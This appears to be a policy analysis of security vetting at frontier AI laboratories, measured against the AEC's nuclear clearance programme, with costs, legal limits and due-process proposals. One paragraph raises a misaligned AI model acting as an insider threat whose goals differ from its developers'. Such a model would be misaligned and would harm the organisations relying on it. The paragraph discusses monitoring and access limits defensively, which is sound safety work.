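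Sabotage is a danger as well as theft. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. An employee who could alter a model would be very useful to such a state, even if they copied nothing.

There is less agreement about who should do the vetting. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants federal agencies to develop the screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. This might need exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for them.

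A more detailed scheme, the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would have companies do the vetting themselves. It sorts a laboratory's jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. From the fourth level up, the company also interviews the person and their references. Only people at the fifth level, which includes the custodians of the weights, may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

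Some officials and politicians have wanted to exclude foreigners altogether. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, until the industry objected. The Washington Times reported that in January 2026 a group of Republican senators urged the Energy Department to ban Chinese nationals from its own laboratories, partly to protect the government's Genesis Mission AI programme. They argued that Chinese nationals were insufficiently vetted.

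### What the companies already do

AI companies have begun to hire people with experience in intelligence work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

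Anthropic told the newspaper that it had strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company warns that people will keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors might put pressure on staff after they join. A company's claim that its own vetting is strict is weak evidence of how well it works, but the filing shows that Anthropic considers the threat serious enough to tell investors about it.

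The threat is also real at OpenAI, which disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. A clearance system might have caught whoever planted the device if that person was an employee, but it would not have stopped an unvetted visitor who could move freely around the building.

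### What the law requires

People doing classified work for the government need clearances, whichever company employs them. Outside that work, the federal measures of June 2026 on AI laboratory security were mostly offers of cooperation. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an order of 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before they release powerful models.

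Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may offer help that includes "assisting with personnel vetting", but companies are not required to take part.

Export controls are compulsory and can affect staff directly. When a company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States, this legally counts as an export to that person's country. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models by all foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls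 on 30 June.

A hearing like the AEC's could not have helped those employees, because the Commerce order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff on the basis of their citizenship, regardless of their individual records. The AEC judged people individually, and even its restrictive policy on foreigners allowed for exceptional cases.

State law also limits how companies can investigate people. Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, where an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character must describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report.

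### Nuclear plants and AI laboratories compared

| | The AEC's programme | Frontier AI laboratories in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Congress made nuclear information secret by subject and required clearances | Export controls, government contracts and voluntary agreements |
| Government's power as a customer | The AEC owned the main plants and paid firms to run them | The government is one customer among many |
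| Foreign staff | From January 1947 to October 1948, 84 foreigners, of whom 28 got a Q clearance | About 70% of leading US-based researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023 |
| Changing employers | Few places outside the programme did the same work | Rival laboratories compete for the same people |
| What needs protecting | Designs, materials and production methods | Weights, research methods and control over how a model behaves |

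The difference in legal authority is large, but Congress could reduce it by passing an Act that treats some AI research as the 1946 Act treated nuclear data. This law would be harder to apply than the 1946 Act, because the wartime nuclear programme developed in secret, while AI companies built on years of published research. The government also tried to control advanced encryption in the 1990s and largely failed.

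The AEC could require a company to promise, before signing a contract, to keep uncleared people away from Restricted Data. A government that only buys services from an AI company can ask for the same promise, but the company can turn the contract down or confine the cleared work to a small team. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but those policies do not include vetting staff. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, this refers to companies that limit government use of their technology.

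The 70% figure for foreign researchers comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited in Just Security. It overstates the share of foreign citizens because it includes naturalized Americans and Americans who studied abroad. Even so, a laboratory could not operate under the AEC's old policy of hiring a foreigner only when no American had comparable skills. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) makes the related point that AI experts brought into government during a crisis would often need clearances that only US citizens can get.

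A clearance also protects secrets less well when employees can move between employers. A metallurgist who left Hanford in 1951 could not easily find another company that made plutonium, whereas an AI researcher can join a competitor and quickly explain a method to new colleagues. Aschenbrenner compared AI secrets with those of trading firms, which keep their secrets well even though an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage. The SL5 draft would restrict custodians of the weights after they leave. For other employees, a clearance would give a laboratory some evidence of their honesty but no indication of where they will work next year.

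The most important difference may be what needs protecting. A company can keep weights on a few servers and limit how fast data can leave them, so it needs to trust only a small number of people. Methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and memories, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, and security controls can't stop someone from remembering an idea. Vetting is therefore most useful for protecting methods, but a company that relied on it would have to vet far more people. Methods are also very valuable. The same RAND report estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

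Clearances also offer no protection against a misaligned AI model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that an AI model working inside a government agency can pose the same danger as an employee if its goals differ from those its developers intended. The same could be true inside an AI company. Background checks, such as interviews with neighbours, don't work on a model, so the company would have to rely on testing, monitoring and limits on what the model can access.

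### Five thousand people at the AEC's rates

From 1947 to 1950 the AEC further reviewed 1.15% of the people investigated, and 0.8% of all those investigated left or were refused clearance. At the same rates, an imagined laboratory of 5,000 people would have about 58 reviews and 40 departures or refusals. The table shows how much the result depends on other assumptions. Its numbers of vetted and foreign staff are invented, and its last two rows assume that 70% of the people reviewed leave or are refused clearance, as at the AEC.

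| Assumption | Reviewed | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| The AEC's rates apply to all 5,000 | 58 | 40 |
| The AEC's rates apply, but only 500 people need vetting | 6 | 4 |
| Everyone is vetted, and 2.2% have doubtful files, as at the AEC's weapons offices | 110 | 77 |
| All 1,500 foreign employees get an automatic review, and the AEC's rates apply to the other 3,500 | 1,540 | 1,078 |

The number of people a laboratory would lose depends partly on luck, but far more on the choice of rules. If each person had a 0.8% chance of being lost, about 95% of such laboratories would lose between 28 and 52 people.

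The true figures could be higher because many AI researchers have family, friends or money abroad, and because continuous vetting would raise new doubts every year. They could be lower because an AI scheme might leave out many of the political beliefs and ties on the AEC's list. The AEC's figures also come from a very different workforce, which included machinists, guards and construction labourers.

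Losing forty people to vetting would take less than 1% of the staff of a laboratory of 5,000, but the company could lose months of work if three of them were among the few dozen who understood a new training method. The figure of forty also leaves out researchers whom the vetting deters from applying.

### How to treat people whose vetting goes badly

The AEC's record is most useful for deciding what should happen after vetting raises a doubt. The following suggestions are inferences from that record, except where another source is named.

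Applicants should be able to respond to doubts about them before a company rejects them on security grounds. The AEC did not allow this until September 1950. Anthropic has good reason to turn away people with false identities quickly, but a genuine applicant with a common name could easily be mistaken for someone else, and a half-hour conversation might clear up the mistake. A full hearing for every candidate would cost too much, but a company could offer one only to people it would otherwise have hired.

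The most difficult choice is how much of the evidence to show the candidate. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies cannot run proper checks for foreign influence if California law entitles the candidate to see the result. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. This would protect sources but recreate the AEC's worst problem, an investigation report that the accused cannot read. President Eisenhower's 1960 order is a better model because it gave the accused the right to question most accusers and provided summaries of secret evidence.

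A researcher's defence may depend on secret work, as a bomb designer's could. If a company asks why someone copied a large file at midnight, the answer might involve an unreleased training method. An outside body could clear a group of lawyers in advance to hear such evidence, so that cases wouldn't have to wait for clearances. The company should not choose the lawyers, since one who needs its approval for future work may be reluctant to oppose it.

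The decision-maker also needs some distance from the people who raised the doubt. Under a purely private scheme, one company could investigate an employee, judge the case and decide whether to keep paying them. The Energy Department now gives its cases to a judge whom the local manager does not appoint. Several AI companies could share a similarly independent panel, with at least one member who understands machine learning well enough to tell an odd experiment from attempted theft.

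Pay matters because a suspension may last for months, as one did at Brookhaven in 1947. If a laboratory stopped paying people at the start of a case, many would resign, and it would never find out whether the doubts about them were justified. Full pay until the decision costs little compared with the value of the work, and it gives the laboratory a reason to decide quickly. Moving someone to less sensitive work would often be better than suspending them on full pay.

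Finally, a vetting system must not become a way to get rid of critics. The AEC's charges against Oppenheimer included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. An AI company might similarly use vetting against a researcher who argues that a model is too dangerous to release, or who reports this to a regulator.

Some of the proposed monitoring makes this risk worse. The SL5 draft reproduces federal guidance that lists disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues as possible warning signs of insider crime. These can be real warning signs, but an employee with a serious safety complaint may also look disgruntled or quarrelsome to a manager who is tired of hearing it. OpenAI's staff were raising concerns about security itself, and a careless monitoring programme could have marked them as a threat.

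Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place whistleblower protection at the second of their five levels, well before they call for cleared staff. That order is right, because people need the protection before a company has the power to use secret evidence against them. The fourth level, though, includes reviews of employees' publications and social media. A rule that policy disagreement and safety reports can never count as derogatory information would help limit such reviews. An outside investigator for retaliation claims, like the one available to employees at the Energy Department's laboratories, would also help.

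### The case for clearances

Companies have limited means of investigating people. For example, a company might see that an applicant has a good degree and no convictions, while an intelligence agency knows that the applicant's former supervisor recruits spies. The SL5 draft restricts its private questionnaire to sources a company can lawfully use, and leaves open whether such vetting could ever be good enough against the most capable states. Aschenbrenner thought only the government had the authority and experience to vet people intensively and threaten them with prison for leaks.

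Competition is another reason. Nevo argues that a company bears only part of the damage when someone steals or sabotages its model, and falls behind if it spends more on security than its rivals. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. The AEC's contractors all had to accept the same security terms, so none could win business by being lax.

Clearances could also help companies defend themselves. Nevo wants key staff to get clearances faster so that the government can share secret intelligence about threats with them. This is a much smaller step than requiring researchers to have clearances for their own work, and it doesn't require a new category of secret information.

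### The case against them

The main harm would be to research. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause in cryptography had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up most of the lead in that field. But a well-run clearance system would do less damage, because it would let cleared people continue the work, which the companies stopped altogether.

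Secrecy may also fail to achieve its purpose. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed, because encryption gets stronger through open research and responsible disclosure. Both objections are more persuasive for cryptography, where anyone can find the same flaw, than for a company's model weights, which a rival would have to steal.

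Vetting also predicts behaviour badly over time, because someone with a clean record can later run into debt, or a foreign government can threaten their parents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that even at their highest security level, cleared staff are an imperfect defence against planted agents. Clearance files on AI researchers would also be an obvious target for theft. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million clearance records from the US government, which revealed who had debts, secrets or relatives abroad.

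### Limiting access instead

A company can avoid much of this by limiting what each person can do. Just Security proposes matching each person's vetting to their access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also have to explain significant foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. A researcher's contacts and conduct would matter more than their nationality, although some Chinese nationals would still have to stay out of certain weapons-related tests.

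Technical limits work even when vetting has failed, and they rarely require anyone to judge a colleague's character. If two people must approve any change to a model, a bribed engineer needs an accomplice. If the connection to the weights is slow enough, nobody can copy them in an afternoon without being noticed. These measures also slow down honest staff, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the strictest ones were worth adopting.

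Someone would still have to check that companies followed the rules. RAND has outlined four ways to do this: government-enforced standards, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help. Authorisation for federal use is closest to the AEC's contracts and would need the least new law. An industry group could more easily run a shared appeal panel.

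The nuclear programme came to rely less on clearances. For example, the AEC shrank the areas at Los Alamos that required one. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) now forbids its offices to process a clearance just to avoid using access controls or physical barriers. An AI laboratory that followed the same rule would work out how few people need access to the model weights before investigating their backgrounds and relatives.
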